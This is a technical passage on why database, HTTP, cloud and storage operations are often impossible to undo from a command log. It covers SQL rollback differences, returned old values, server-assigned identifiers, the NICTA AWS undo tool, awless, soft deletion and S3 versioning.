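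`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open'`

Now all 10 orders are closed. We can tell from the log that every row the command changed had been open, but not which rows those were. Setting every "closed" order to "open" would also open the 7 that were closed before the command ran.

If an order can only be open or closed, each of the 10 could have been either before the command ran, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible prior states lead to the same result. Databases usually report how many rows a command changed. If that number was 3, 120 possible prior states remain, one for each way of choosing 3 orders from 10. For a single order, the count is enough to work out the prior state. If the command closes order 4 only if it is open, a count of 1 means order 4 was open, and a count of 0 means there is nothing to undo.

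A condition can make arithmetic impossible to undo even when the arithmetic itself has an exact inverse. Take "add 5 to the stock of every product with fewer than 10 units". A product with 8 units goes to 13, and a product that already had 13 stays there. Subtracting 5 from both would restore the first but leave the second 5 units too low. Only final figures from 10 to 14 are ambiguous, so a test on products that started with fewer than 5 units would miss the problem. Adding 5 to every product in the category "mugs" does not have this problem, as long as nobody has moved products in or out of the category since.

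Reversing a DELETE takes an INSERT with a value for every column that can't be left to a default. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 7` supplies only one of those values, the id. A condition such as "older than 30 days" supplies none, and the cut-off date can't be worked out from the log unless the log records when the command ran. The command is enough only when it names every value in the deleted rows, as it can for a table of ticket labels whose only columns are ticket and label.

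Cascades extend a deletion to rows that the command doesn't mention. In a relational database, an order can refer to its customer through a foreign key, a column that must match a row in another table. If the table's designer set `ON DELETE CASCADE` on that key, deleting the customer also deletes the orders, along with any order lines that refer to them in the same way. `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 12` might therefore remove 1 row or 5,000, depending on the table definitions.

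The reported row count may not show this, since SQLite's documentation states that its count leaves out rows changed through foreign keys. Under another rule, ON DELETE SET NULL, the database keeps the orders but sets their customer column to NULL. Reinserting customer 12 then doesn't reconnect any orders, because neither the command nor the orders show which ones belonged to that customer.

In SQL, TRUNCATE empties an entire table. The log has the table's name but no condition that might hint at what the rows contained. In the PostgreSQL database, adding CASCADE also empties every table that refers to the named one, including rows that had no connection to the deleted data. MySQL, another database, usually reports "0 rows affected" after a TRUNCATE, which according to its manual should be read as "no information".

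DROP TABLE removes the table definition along with the rows. An earlier CREATE TABLE in the same log may supply the column names, but recreating the table also requires every later change to its structure, its indexes and its access rights. A log that begins after the table's creation may have none of these.

### What a transaction can still roll back

Until a transaction commits, the database keeps the data it needs to restore the old rows. ROLLBACK uses this data rather than working backwards from the commands. Most systems commit each statement as soon as it finishes unless the caller has started a transaction, so the caller has to decide beforehand that an undo might be necessary.

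UPDATE and DELETE can roll back in all the systems below, with one qualification. MySQL lets each table use a different storage engine, and some of them, including the older MyISAM engine, don't support transactions. The systems differ more in how they treat TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE. According to their documentation, a caller who has started a transaction and not yet committed it has these options:

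| System | Roll back UPDATE and DELETE? | Roll back TRUNCATE? | Roll back DROP TABLE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft SQL Server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SQLite | Yes | Has no such command | Yes |
| MySQL | Yes, with the default InnoDB engine | No | No |
| Oracle Database | Yes | No | No |

In MySQL and Oracle, TRUNCATE and DROP TABLE commit the current transaction before they run, which also makes any earlier changes in that transaction permanent. (MySQL's DROP TEMPORARY TABLE doesn't commit the transaction, but a rollback doesn't restore the temporary table either.) Suppose an agent starts a transaction in MySQL, deletes some customers, truncates a scratch table and then notices that it deleted the wrong customers. ROLLBACK can't restore them, because the TRUNCATE has already committed the deletion. In PostgreSQL, ROLLBACK would undo the whole sequence. An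 agent that has learned from PostgreSQL that these commands are safe to try inside a transaction can lose data in MySQL or Oracle.

Keeping a transaction open while a person reviews the agent's work makes other programs wait if they want to change the same rows. In PostgreSQL, a TRUNCATE blocks every other use of the table, including reads, until the transaction ends. A delay of a few seconds is tolerable, but a delay of several hours rarely is. Many agents can't keep the transaction open at all, because the tool commits before it returns, as the SQLite tool in *Can You Undo It?* did.

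### Web APIs and data stores

*HTTP Semantics*, the current standard for web requests, defines PUT as a request to create a resource or replace its state with the content that the caller sends. A PUT that sends only a product's name and price can therefore erase its stock figure and supplier. The logged request contains neither the old values nor the names of the erased fields.

The standard requires the server to answer a PUT with status 201 if the request created the resource, and with 200 or 204 if it changed an existing one. After a 201, the obvious undo is a DELETE at the same address. After a 200 or 204, the caller knows that earlier content existed, but the standard doesn't require the server to return it.

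Under the HTTP standard, DELETE removes the connection between an address and the data it points to, much like the Unix `rm` command. The server doesn't have to erase the stored data. But HTTP has no method that reverses a DELETE, so unless a particular API adds a restore call, it is a hard delete for the caller even if the data is still on the server's disks. A request to delete `/customers/12` can also set off cascades on the server, which the caller can't predict from the address.

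A common format for PATCH requests is JSON Merge Patch, in which the caller sends only the fields to change, with their new values, and null stands for removing a field. To close a ticket and take it away from its current owner, an agent sends:

`{"status": "closed", "assignee": null}`

The log records that the agent changed the status and the assignee, but not that the status had been "waiting" and the assignee had been Ana. A PATCH request omits old values because the server already has the current ticket and needs only the changes. To send the old values, the caller would have to read the ticket first, which takes an extra request, and the values could be out of date by the time the change arrives. Many APIs respond to a PATCH with the complete updated ticket, which is convenient for display but doesn't include the old status.

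The request format can make an addition as hard to undo as an overwrite. JSON Merge Patch can't change part of an array, so an agent that wants to add "urgent" to a ticket's labels has to send the complete new list. If the log contains "billing, refund, urgent", a reader can't tell which label is new. JSON Patch avoids this problem because it has an "add" operation for arrays.

Key-value stores usually have a command that overwrites a key's value regardless of what it was. In Redis, an in-memory store, SET replaces whatever the key held, even a value of another type, such as a list. SET returns "OK" whether the key was new or held a list of 10,000 items. By default, it also discards the key's expiry time, when Redis would have deleted the key automatically.

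In Amazon S3, uploading an object of any size under an existing name replaces the old object and its descriptive metadata, and the response describes the new object. Unless the bucket keeps old versions, no operation lets the caller restore the old object. S3's bulk delete also reports success for names that never existed, so the response's list of "deleted" objects may include names with no content to restore.

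### Calls that return what they replaced

Some APIs let the caller ask for the old data in the same call that destroys it. If the log keeps the response, the operation becomes undoable from the response. In SQL, several database systems support a RETURNING clause for this. With it, the agent could have closed the open orders like this:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'closed' WHERE status = 'open' RETURNING id`

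Suppose the database returns order numbers 2, 5 and 9. These identify the rows, and the condition gives their old status, so the response doesn't need to include it. The inverse sets the status of those three orders back to "open".

An update that overwrites many different values can be undone from its response only if the response includes the old values. By default, RETURNING on an UPDATE gives the values after the change, so an agent that sets every mug's price to $10 and asks for the prices gets $10 in every row. PostgreSQL 18, released in September 2025, lets the caller request `old.price` as well. SQL Server's OUTPUT clause can also return both, using "deleted" for the old row and "inserted" for the new one.

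In DynamoDB, Amazon's key-value and document database, the ReturnValues parameter controls whether a write or delete returns the earlier data. The default, NONE, returns nothing. ALL_OLD returns the complete earlier item, and for updates, UPDATED_OLD returns only the earlier values of the attributes that changed. Returning these values uses no read capacity, so there is little reason to keep the default in an agent's tools.

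| Call | What the response contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| SQL DELETE with RETURNING * | Every column of each row deleted directly | Rows in other tables that a cascade deleted or changed |
| SQL UPDATE with RETURNING * | The rows as they are after the change | The values that the update replaced |
| PostgreSQL 18 UPDATE with RETURNING old.* | The rows as they were | Changes that triggers or cascades made in other tables |
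| DynamoDB put or delete with ALL_OLD | The complete earlier item, if there was one | Changes that other programs made in reaction |
| DynamoDB update with UPDATED_OLD | Earlier values of the changed attributes | Attributes that the update left alone |
| Redis GETDEL | The string that the key held | The key's expiry time |
| Redis SET with the GET option | The string that the key held | The key's expiry time |

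(A trigger is a procedure that the database runs automatically when a row changes.)

If an agent sets a "discount" attribute in DynamoDB and UPDATED_OLD returns nothing for it, the item had no discount before, so the undo should remove the attribute. The log reader needs both the arguments and the response to work this out. DynamoDB stores expiry times as ordinary attributes, so ALL_OLD includes them.

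In Redis, restoring a deleted key without its expiry time can create a security problem. Websites often use Redis to store login sessions that expire after a set time, such as 30 minutes. If an agent removes a session with GETDEL and someone restores it with a plain SET of the returned value, the session works again and never expires. GETDEL also works only on strings and returns an error for lists and other structures.

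Bulk calls tend to lack an option to return the old values. DynamoDB's batch write doesn't return the items it deletes or replaces, and SQL's TRUNCATE has no RETURNING clause. An agent that switches from single deletions to a bulk call for speed may therefore lose the old values when it is destroying the most data.

This depends on the response arriving. When GETDEL runs, the reply may be the only copy of the value, so the value can be lost if the connection drops before the reply arrives. A database transaction removes most of this risk. The tool starts a transaction, runs DELETE with RETURNING, saves the returned rows in a durable log and only then commits. If the connection fails before the commit, the database rolls back the deletion, and if it fails during the commit, the rows are already in the log. PostgreSQL can also delete rows and insert them into an archive table in a single statement,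 so either both changes happen or neither does.

Saving responses makes the log larger and more sensitive. For example, if an agent uses DELETE with RETURNING to erase a customer's personal data at their request, the saved response puts a copy of that data in the agent's log, and someone then has to erase that copy too.

The agent's own context is a poor substitute for such a log. In the Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one user describes GitHub Copilot mangling a file, then saying it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. By then, its context no longer held enough of the original. Another commenter had seen coding tools cut a command's output until it was useless. If a tool shortens a list of 400 deleted rows to the first 20 before anything saves it, the other 380 are lost even though the caller asked for them.

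## How do server-assigned identifiers get in the way of undo?

A command that creates something usually destroys no data, but it often doesn't identify what it created. To launch a virtual machine on EC2, Amazon's service for renting computers, an agent calls RunInstances with a disk image, a machine size and the number of machines. EC2 chooses an identifier such as i-0a12b34c56d78e90f and returns it in the response. TerminateInstances, the call that undoes the launch, needs that identifier. If an agent launches three identical machines with three calls, the command log contains three identical entries, none of which identifies a machine.

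Databases often assign row ids in the same way. `INSERT INTO customers (name) VALUES ('Ana')` doesn't specify an id, so the database takes the next number from a counter called a sequence. Undoing the insert requires a DELETE with that id, since deleting every customer called Ana could remove older ones too. With a RETURNING clause, the database includes the new id in its response, so an agent that logs responses can undo the insert.

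Even without the response, a creation is easier to undo than an overwrite, because the new object exists and someone can look for it. The difficulty is telling it apart from similar objects.

### When the response never arrives

Suppose the connection drops after EC2 has created a machine but before the reply reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout and tries again with a new request:

| Event | On the service | In the agent's log |
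|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for a machine | No machine yet | Image, size and number |
| EC2 creates the machine | Machine A is running | No change |
| The connection drops | Machine A is running | "Timed out" |
| The agent sends a new request | Machines A and B are running | The identifier of B |

An undo based on this log terminates B and leaves A running, so the customer keeps paying for A. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the first request succeeded, because a request that never reached EC2 would time out in the same way.

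If the agent lists all the machines and finds a new one, it may be one that a colleague launched in the same minute. The list may also be out of date. AWS describes the EC2 API as eventually consistent, which means a new machine can take a while to appear in the results of other calls. If the agent finds no new machine right after a timeout, the launch may still have succeeded.

Some databases let a program retrieve a generated id after the insert. MySQL provides LAST_INSERT_ID() for this, but it keeps the value separately for each connection, so if the connection drops, the program can no longer retrieve the id with it.

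### Giving the object a name in advance

The simplest remedy is to let the caller choose the identifier. Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs across many computers, does this for most objects. When the caller asks to create an object named "web", Kubernetes rejects the request if an object of that kind already has that name in the same namespace (a subdivision of the system). If the request succeeds, deleting "web" undoes it. But the caller can instead put a prefix such as "web-" in a field called generateName, and Kubernetes adds a random ending. The arguments then contain only the prefix, so the caller needs the full name from the response to undo the creation.

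If the response is lost, an agent that chose a readable name can't be sure who created the object, as with any strict creation. If the name is long and random, the agent's request almost certainly created any object that has it. A random UUID, a standard 128-bit identifier, contains 122 random bits, so the chance that any two of a billion such identifiers match is about 1 in 10¹⁹. The agent has to save the name before it sends the request, or a crash can lose the name along with the response.

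EC2 assigns machine identifiers itself, but it accepts a client token from the caller, a string of up to 64 characters that identifies the request. If the agent repeats a launch with the same token and parameters, EC2 returns the original machine's identifier instead of launching another. If the parameters differ, it returns an error. AWS states that a token remains valid for at least 24 hours after the machine is terminated.

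Repeating the launch is an awkward way to begin an undo, though, because it creates a machine if the first request never arrived. EC2 also lets the caller list machines by client token, which avoids that risk. Both methods require the token to be in the log. If the caller doesn't supply a token, Amazon's software generates a random one. This protects automatic retries of that call but doesn't help an agent that restarts after a crash with only its own arguments.

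Tokens also expire. Under the Idempotency-Key header that Jena and Dalal proposed, each service sets how long it stores a key. After the service deletes the key, repeating the request creates a second object, so an undo procedure that relies on repeating the request may work an hour after the mistake but fail a month later.

If a service offers neither option, the agent can create the object with a unique tag and search for that tag later. EC2 accepts tags in the launch call, so the machine has its tag from the start. This doesn't help if the service accepts tags only in a separate call, because that call needs the identifier the agent is missing.

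EC2 doesn't require tags to be unique, and anyone with permission can change them. If a colleague copies a machine's settings, including its tags, an undo that deletes every machine with matching tags would also delete the colleague's machine. Checking the creation time and the other arguments before deleting reduces that risk.

### When the recreated object is a different object

Server-assigned identifiers can also prevent a deletion from being fully undone, even if someone kept a complete copy of the object an agent deleted. Creating a new object from the copy restores the contents, but the service gives the new object a new identifier, and existing references still point to the old one.

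*Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), a patent on a method for testing cloud operations, gives the example of a terminated virtual machine. The user can launch a new one from the same disk image, but can't get back the old identifier or public network name if other users have since taken them. An alarm that monitored the old machine by its identifier doesn't monitor the new one, and scripts that contain the old identifier stop working.

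In Kubernetes, recreating an object under its old name isn't enough either, because every object also gets its own UID. According to the official documentation, UIDs exist to distinguish between successive objects that look alike. For example, a program gets disk space through an object called a claim, and the disk volume records the claim's name and UID. If an agent deletes the claim and someone recreates it from a copy, the new claim has the same name but a different UID. If the administrator has set the volume to outlive its claim, the volume still holds the data, but the new claim can't use it until someone edits the volume's record.

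Restoring a group of related objects can cause another deletion. A Kubernetes object can refer to its owner by name and UID, and a clean-up process deletes objects whose owners no longer exist. If someone restores an owner and its dependents from copies, the owner gets a new UID but the dependents still refer to the old one, so the clean-up process deletes them again. To prevent this, they have to create the owner first, read its new UID and put that into the copies of the dependents.

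A system may deliberately prevent a recreated object from regaining the original's permissions. In AWS's access system, IAM, a role is an identity with a set of permissions, and a policy can allow a particular role to use a resource. Someone writing the policy enters the role's readable name, but IAM stores the role's internal identifier. Recreating a deleted role under the same name therefore doesn't restore the access that the policy granted, even if the purpose is only to undo the deletion. According to AWS, this reduces the risk that someone gains access by deleting a trusted role and creating their own with the same name.

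Database rows are easier to restore, because the person restoring them can often supply the old id. PostgreSQL allows this even for a column that always generates its own numbers, if the INSERT includes OVERRIDING SYSTEM VALUE. Its sequences don't roll back when a transaction fails, so a later customer doesn't normally receive a deleted customer's number. SQLite may reuse the highest number after that row is deleted, unless the table has an AUTOINCREMENT column, whose counter table survived an undo in the SQLite experiments. If customer 12 was the newest and an agent deletes that row, the next customer becomes number 12. The old row then can't be restored under its own number, and a link to customer 12 in an old email leads to the wrong person.

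An agent that works through a web API may not be able to choose a restored record's identifier, as a database administrator can. Many APIs ignore or reject an id in a creation request, so a restored customer gets a new one. Someone then has to record which old id the new one replaced and update every reference, but they usually can't change references in other companies' systems, printed documents or people's bookmarks. If the service has a restore call that keeps the identifier, using it avoids these problems.

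### An undo facility for Amazon's cloud

Weber, Wada and their colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research centre, made the most thorough attempt to deal with these problems in one API when they built an undo facility for AWS between 2012 and 2014. Their 2013 slides divide troublesome operations into two groups. Deleting a resource, such as a virtual disk, is completely irreversible. A partly reversible operation has an apparent opposite that restores only some of a resource's properties.

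Stopping a machine, as in the earlier example, is partly reversible. Data61 (2014), the research organisation that distributed the tool, lists public network names, internal addresses and startup times as properties that change whenever a machine stops. Its slides also mention the identifier, but an EC2 machine keeps that when it stops and loses it only when it is terminated.

Stopping a machine on the original EC2 platform also detached any Elastic IP, a fixed public address that customers can reserve and attach to a machine. Undoing the stop therefore took two calls, first to start the machine and then to reattach the address. The stop command contained the machine's identifier but not the address, so nobody could write the second call from that command alone.

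The NICTA tool gets the missing information from a checkpoint. Before making changes, the administrator types `aws-checkpoint`, and the tool saves the state of the cloud resources on the administrator's computer. To undo the changes, `aws-rollback` records the current state, and a planner searches for a sequence of API calls that leads from there to the saved state. Reversing the original commands one by one might not work, because some calls are possible only when other resources are in the right state. The planner also prepares alternatives where it can, in case a call fails.

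### Projection and the undoability check

The group uses "projection" to mean leaving out of the model any properties that undo doesn't have to restore, such as startup times. Projection can also leave out possible failures. EC2 resources occasionally get stuck in a state such as "initializing" and stop responding to API calls, and only a person can fix them. In Wada and Weber's example, an attempt to start a machine can either succeed or leave the machine permanently failed. No plan can reverse that failure, so the operation isn't undoable. Once projection removes the failure from the model, stopping the machine undoes the start, but the result doesn't cover machines that do get stuck.

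A careless user could make any operation count as undoable by removing every property it changes. Wada and Weber therefore define a maximal projection, which makes the operations undoable but would no longer do so if the user restored any removed part. The user then gives up no more than necessary, but the remaining properties may not be the ones the business needs.

The check then looks for a plan from each possible later state back to the earlier one. Wada and Weber call an operation strongly undoable if the plans are certain to work, and weakly undoable if some of them may fail depending on how their steps turn out.

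The pseudocode in the slides reverses the direction and searches for a plan from the earlier state to the later one. Such a plan almost always exists, because running the operation is one, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would classify nearly every operation as undoable. The patent's definition and flow chart both give the correct direction, from the later state to the earlier one.

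An administrator can run the check in advance for all possible states, or just before an operation for the current state alone. The advance check can reject an operation because of a state that never occurs. The later check avoids this but takes time, because it has to read the state of the cloud first.

Weber and colleagues' 11.0-second run was an advance check of 35 operations on machines, disks, snapshots, addresses, security groups, tags and auto-scaling groups. The user can reuse the result until the projection changes. Carrying out a rollback takes much longer, and a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds to run. In practical cases from the group's own daily work, such as enlarging a disk or adding a second database server, the longest plan needed had 20 steps.

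The paper behind the slides, *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013), describes a positive result as a formal guarantee that any sequence of the checked calls can be undone. In a later paper, Daum and colleagues, including Weber, withdraw part of that claim. To save time, the 2013 program tests only some of the states in which an operation can run, and assumes that facts it treats as irrelevant are false. They point out that it may therefore miss a state from which the operation cannot be undone and wrongly classify the operation as undoable.

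The program can also reject an operation that can be undone. The model of "start a machine" required only that the machine be stopped and left out the fact that a stopped machine had no address attached. The program therefore tested impossible states, found no way back to them and rejected the operation. Someone had to add the missing conditions by hand.

With those conditions in place, Daum and colleagues found that the 2013 program classified every operation in its own model correctly. It rejected only the creation of an automatically scaling group. That operation can't be undone exactly, but the API offers a way to reach a state where every fact that was true before is true again, which the planner counts as at least as good as the earlier state. A sound version of the check took about 15 seconds for the whole model, compared with about 3 for the older method on the same task. The extra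 12 seconds seem well worth it for a check that an administrator runs once and reuses.

### Postponing the deletion

The 2013 API could not restore a deleted disk, so the group's tool postpones deletion. After a checkpoint, it turns each deletion into a pseudo-delete, which hides the resource from the command line but leaves it in Amazon's cloud. `aws-undelete` or a rollback makes the resource visible again, with the same identifier and contents. The tool deletes the resource only when the administrator types `aws-commit`, and it can't reverse the deletion after that.

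This changes what "delete" means in the log. Before the commit, an undo needs only the name of the hidden resource, which the delete command contains. The undoability check's positive results depend on this change, because the model the group tested included pseudo-delete and its reverse.

Data61 warns that the customer pays for hidden resources until the commit, so waiting longer to commit costs more. The tool controls only the command line, so hidden resources remain visible in Amazon's web console, where a colleague can permanently delete them. Rolling back the termination of a running machine involves starting it again, so the machine keeps its identifier but may return with a different public address.

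The released tool supported disk volumes, machines and Elastic IP addresses, but only partly supported other resources. Its makers warned that it might still contain bugs. A follow-up, *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020), speeds up the search for a rollback plan by working on parts of the plan in parallel, and keeps improving the plan until it is optimal or time runs out.

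### What has changed in EC2 since 2013

Some of the group's examples no longer hold. AWS has retired the original platform, EC2-Classic, and machines now run in private networks with different rules:

| After stopping and starting a machine | EC2-Classic | EC2 now |
|---|---|---|
| Machine identifier | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Internal IPv4 address | Changes | Stays the same |
| Automatically assigned public IPv4 address | Changes | Changes |
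| Elastic IP address | Comes off the machine | Stays attached |
| Recorded launch time | Changes | Changes |

Undoing a stop is therefore simpler than it was. If the machine has an Elastic IP, starting it restores nearly everything that other programs rely on. A stop still erases the machine's memory, unless the user chose hibernation, and it erases anything on the host computer's temporary disks. The group's model didn't cover the internal state of machines, which the slides leave to future work.

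A customer who releases an Elastic IP address can now recover it if no other account has taken it. The recovery request must include the address, so the log has to show it. Many logs show only the identifier that AWS assigned to the reservation, because the release call takes that identifier. AWS has also added a Recycle Bin that can keep deleted disk snapshots, machine images and, since late 2025, disk volumes, provided the customer set it up before the deletion.

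Anyone using the 2013 model today would have to revise it operation by operation, because its results depend on the details of EC2, even though the general method does not.

### awless, a tool that reverts from its log

awless, a command-line tool for AWS, works from a log of commands, whereas the NICTA tool compares saved states. The French company Wallix last released awless in 2018. An independent developer maintains a modernised version, and pkg.go.dev's *awless* (2026) documents its features. `awless log` lists past changes, and `awless revert` reverses a chosen one.

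According to the documentation, users can revert "executed templates and resources creation". A template is a short script of commands such as `create vpc cidr=10.0.0.0/16`, which makes a private network. The reference for the original code, pkg.go.dev's *template* (2018), lists a test for whether a template can be reverted but doesn't specify which commands pass it, as the source code does. Reverting goes through the commands in reverse order, turning "create" into "delete" and swapping "attach" with "detach" and "start" with "stop". With few exceptions, the code doesn't revert updates or deletions, for which the log lacks the old data.

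For each run, awless logs the template's text, its author, the region, the account profile and the values that the user filled in. It also logs each command with its result and any error. When a command creates an object, the result is the new object's identifier. To revert the example, awless takes the identifier from the result and deletes that network. Without the saved result, it would have only the range of addresses, which several networks may share.

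The region and profile matter because the same command can run in different accounts. According to the changelog in Wallix (2018), awless began logging the profile in August 2017 and including it in the revert command it suggests. Before that, someone who had switched accounts could have run a suggested revert against the wrong account.

A command log can go out of date or be wrong, as problems in the maintained version of awless show. The developer renamed a parameter from "https-behaviour" to "https-behavior", so awless can no longer revert older entries that created a content distribution and use the British spelling. The logged identifier is still correct, so a person can delete the distribution by hand.

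In another case, a programming error made awless send an empty request when a user updated a certain kind of load balancer, so the logged command described a change that AWS never received. The developer has fixed this error and another that wrote passwords to the log in plain text. Without the passwords, awless can still undo a creation, because the deletion needs only the identifier, but anyone recreating a deleted user or database from the log has to find the password elsewhere.

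awless logs only the changes that people make through awless. If a colleague has attached a disk to a new machine through the web console, the log has no record of it, and the revert may fail or leave the disk behind. Reverting a stop by starting the machine has the limits that Weber's group described, because awless doesn't save the machine's old public address and couldn't ask EC2 for it if it did.

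## How do soft deletion and version history change what can be undone?

awless can't revert a deletion because its log doesn't contain the deleted data. A service can remove that obstacle by keeping the data itself. With soft deletion, a delete call hides an object without erasing it. With versioning, the service keeps the old contents when someone overwrites an object. An undo then only has to tell the service which object or version to bring back. (The NICTA group's pseudo-delete imitated this from the customer's side.)

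### What a soft delete changes

In a typical soft-deletion design, each object has a field for its deletion time, which is empty while the object is in use. Deleting object 12 fills in the field but leaves the contents unchanged, and ordinary reads and listings then skip the object. Restoring it empties the field. If the service accepts delete calls only for objects in use, the field was empty before the call, so anyone who finds delete(12) in a log knows that restore(12) undoes it.

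NetApp's *RestoreDeletedVolume* documents a call of this form for the company's storage systems. The call takes only the deleted volume's number and makes the volume available again immediately. The volume keeps the same number, so existing references to it remain valid.

The inverse fails if the service also reports success for objects that are already in the trash. As with the "urgent" labels, reversing every logged call would then undo a colleague's work too, by restoring objects the colleague had deleted earlier.

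Some soft deletes also do more than hide the object. Roboflow, whose customers train image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a trash for 30 days. However, Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* states that deleting a project cancels any training job in progress. Restoring the project may therefore not recover the hours of training. The database company Neo4j also allows 30 days to recover a project, but its *Delete and restore projects* states that resource usage stops as soon as someone deletes the project. Programs that depend on the project presumably fail until someone restores it.

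The name of a call doesn't show whether it is a soft delete. Neo4j's soft delete is an ordinary DELETE request to the project's address. The hosting company Akamai's command for deleting a disk volume looks similar, with the word "delete" and a volume number, but Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that the deletion can't be undone.

Whether a call can be undone from its arguments alone can depend on a setting. *Extending immutability* (Iaso, 2026) describes soft deletion at Tigris, the storage company where Iaso works. A call named ForceDeleteBucket deletes a bucket (a named container for files) and everything in it. If soft deletion is turned on for the bucket, a restore call that takes the bucket's name brings back the bucket and its contents. If it is off, the deletion is permanent, and Tigris's support staff can't reverse it. The setting is part of the state before the call, and a command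 log doesn't include it.

### A file's history in Amazon S3

S3 keeps old versions only in buckets whose owner has turned versioning on. It then gives every upload a version ID, a string that S3 chooses and returns in the response. Suppose an agent uploads stock.csv, uploads it again with a new figure and then deletes it, and someone later undoes the deletion and the second upload. With single letters in place of the real IDs, which are much longer, the sequence looks like this:

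| Call | ID in the response | Versions afterwards, newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Upload stock.csv containing "12" | A | A ("12") |
| Upload stock.csv containing "20" | B | B ("20"), A ("12") |
| Delete stock.csv | M | M (delete marker), B ("20"), A ("12") |
| Delete version M of stock.csv | M | B ("20"), A ("12") |
| Delete version B of stock.csv | B | A ("12") |

A program that requests stock.csv without specifying a version gets the newest one. After the third call, the newest version is a delete marker, which has no contents, so S3 returns a "404 Not Found" error as if the file didn't exist. Deleting the marker makes B the newest version again, and then deleting B makes A the newest. Iaso suspects that delete markers are an internal detail of S3's database that Amazon has exposed to its customers, and prefers a separate restore call that hides such details.

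Versioning therefore lets the caller undo both the overwrite and the deletion by using the responses. The commands contain only the file's name, but undoing each one requires the ID of the version or marker it created. If the log lacks the responses, the caller can list the versions of stock.csv with their IDs and times, but someone then has to work out which ones the agent created.

Undoing a write by deleting its specific version ID preserves later writes. Suppose an agent uploads version B, which contains a mistake, and a colleague then uploads version C. Deleting B leaves C as the newest version, whereas a script that deleted "the newest version" would remove the colleague's work and make B current again. But if the colleague made C by editing a copy of B, the mistake is also in C, and deleting B doesn't remove it.

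The last call in the table permanently deletes B, so the undo can't itself be reversed. AWS's documentation also describes copying version A onto the name stock.csv, which is safer. S3 then stores A's contents as a new version and keeps B as an earlier one. The copy uses some storage, but B can still be restored if it turns out to have been right.

An agent needs one permission to delete a file by name, which only adds a marker, and another to delete a particular version. Without the second, it can't destroy any version. But a marker is itself a version, so the agent can't undo a deletion by removing the marker, and someone with more access has to do it. The agent can still restore the contents by copying an old version, if it has permission to read it.

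### Which S3 calls remain permanent

A delete call that includes a version ID is permanent, though deleting a marker this way loses no data. The third and last calls in the table differ only in one optional parameter. If a log keeps the operation and the file name but drops optional parameters, its reader can't tell a deletion that takes one call to undo from one that destroyed the data.

The owner can suspend versioning but can't turn it off once it is on. During a suspension, S3 keeps the existing versions and gives every new upload the version ID "null". A name can have only one null version at a time, so a second upload to the same name permanently replaces the first. Deleting a file by name permanently removes its null version, if it has one, and puts a delete marker in its place. Versions with other IDs survive both operations.

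Files that someone uploaded before turning versioning on also have the ID "null". Turning it on doesn't change them, and the next upload stores a new version and keeps the null version behind it, so the original is safe from ordinary overwrites and deletions. It becomes vulnerable again if someone later suspends versioning. In this example, the January prices date from before versioning:

| Event | Versions of prices.csv afterwards, newest first |
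|---|---|
| Owner turns versioning on | null (January prices) |
| Agent uploads the February prices | A (February prices), null (January prices) |
| Owner suspends versioning | A (February prices), null (January prices) |
| Agent uploads the March prices | null (March prices), A (February prices) |

The March upload destroys the January prices, which were two versions back, though it appears to replace the February ones. An agent that checked for an old version before uploading would have found two and might have concluded the upload was safe.

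Classifying a logged S3 call requires knowing whether versioning was on, off or suspended when the call ran. The bucket's current setting isn't enough, because it may have changed since. For uploads, the response helps, since S3 returns a proper version ID only while versioning is on. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first enabling versioning before writing to the bucket, so an agent that turns it on just before a risky job should allow for that delay.

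### Retention windows and who can end them

By default, S3 keeps old versions indefinitely and charges for each at its full size. A 1 GB file that a program overwrites every day therefore takes up about 30 GB after a month. Many owners add a rule that deletes old versions after a set number of days, which creates a retention window. Other services come with a window. Their documentation gives these terms:

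| Service | Retention window | Are overwrites covered? | Who can end it early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 versioning | No limit unless the owner sets one | Yes | Anyone allowed to delete versions, unless a lock protects them |
| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days by default, up to 90 | Yes | Nobody |
| Azure Blob Storage soft delete | 1 to 365 days | The contents are, the metadata isn't | Nobody by default, but the owner can allow purging of old versions |
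| Gmail trash | 30 days | Sent and received mail can't change | The user |
| Google Drive trash | 30 days | Not by the trash, but Drive keeps earlier versions for a time | The file's owner |
| AWS encryption keys | 7 to 30 days, 30 by default | Doesn't apply | Nobody, below 7 days |
| Azure Key Vault keys | 7 to 90 days, 90 by default | Yes, a new key version leaves the old one in place | Anyone allowed to purge, unless purge protection is on |

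Recovery windows can be much shorter than these. According to NetApp, a deleted FlexVol volume stays in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default, so a volume that an agent deletes on Friday evening may be unrecoverable by Saturday morning. Some services show the caller the recovery deadline. AWS's Recycle Bin lists each deleted volume's ID with the date and time its retention period expires, according to *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*.

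Google Cloud Storage's restore call needs the object's name and its version number, called a "generation". The reply to a deletion doesn't include the generation, so a caller who didn't record it beforehand has to list the deleted objects to find it. Azure's undelete call needs only the name. In both services, the protection depends on a setting that an administrator can change. On Azure, an administrator can purge a deleted file early by turning soft deletion off, undeleting the file and deleting it again. Azure's soft deletion for files doesn't cover deletion of their container, which has a separate setting.

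Early purging has legitimate uses, such as erasing personal data at a customer's request or removing a password someone uploaded by mistake. It also lets an agent make its own mistake permanent. Tigris keeps deleted files for 7 days by default and 90 at most, but a single call with a file's name and version purges it sooner. An agent trying to free up space might reasonably make that call.

Gmail's API separates the two kinds of deletion more clearly. The trash call takes a message's ID, and an untrash call with the same ID undoes it. The delete call skips the trash and is permanent, and Google's documentation advises developers to use the trash call instead. The "Delete" button in Gmail only moves a message to the trash. An agent with only the "modify" permission can read, send and trash mail but can't permanently delete it. Drive's API has a permanent delete call too, and using it on a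 folder also deletes the files inside that belong to the same user.

Encryption keys get long waiting periods because deleting one can make all the data encrypted with it unreadable. If a company loses the key to 10 TB of files, the files are still on its disks but nobody can read them. AWS has no call that deletes one of its own keys immediately. The caller schedules the deletion, and AWS disables the key during the waiting period, so any program that still needs the key fails while the caller can still cancel the deletion.

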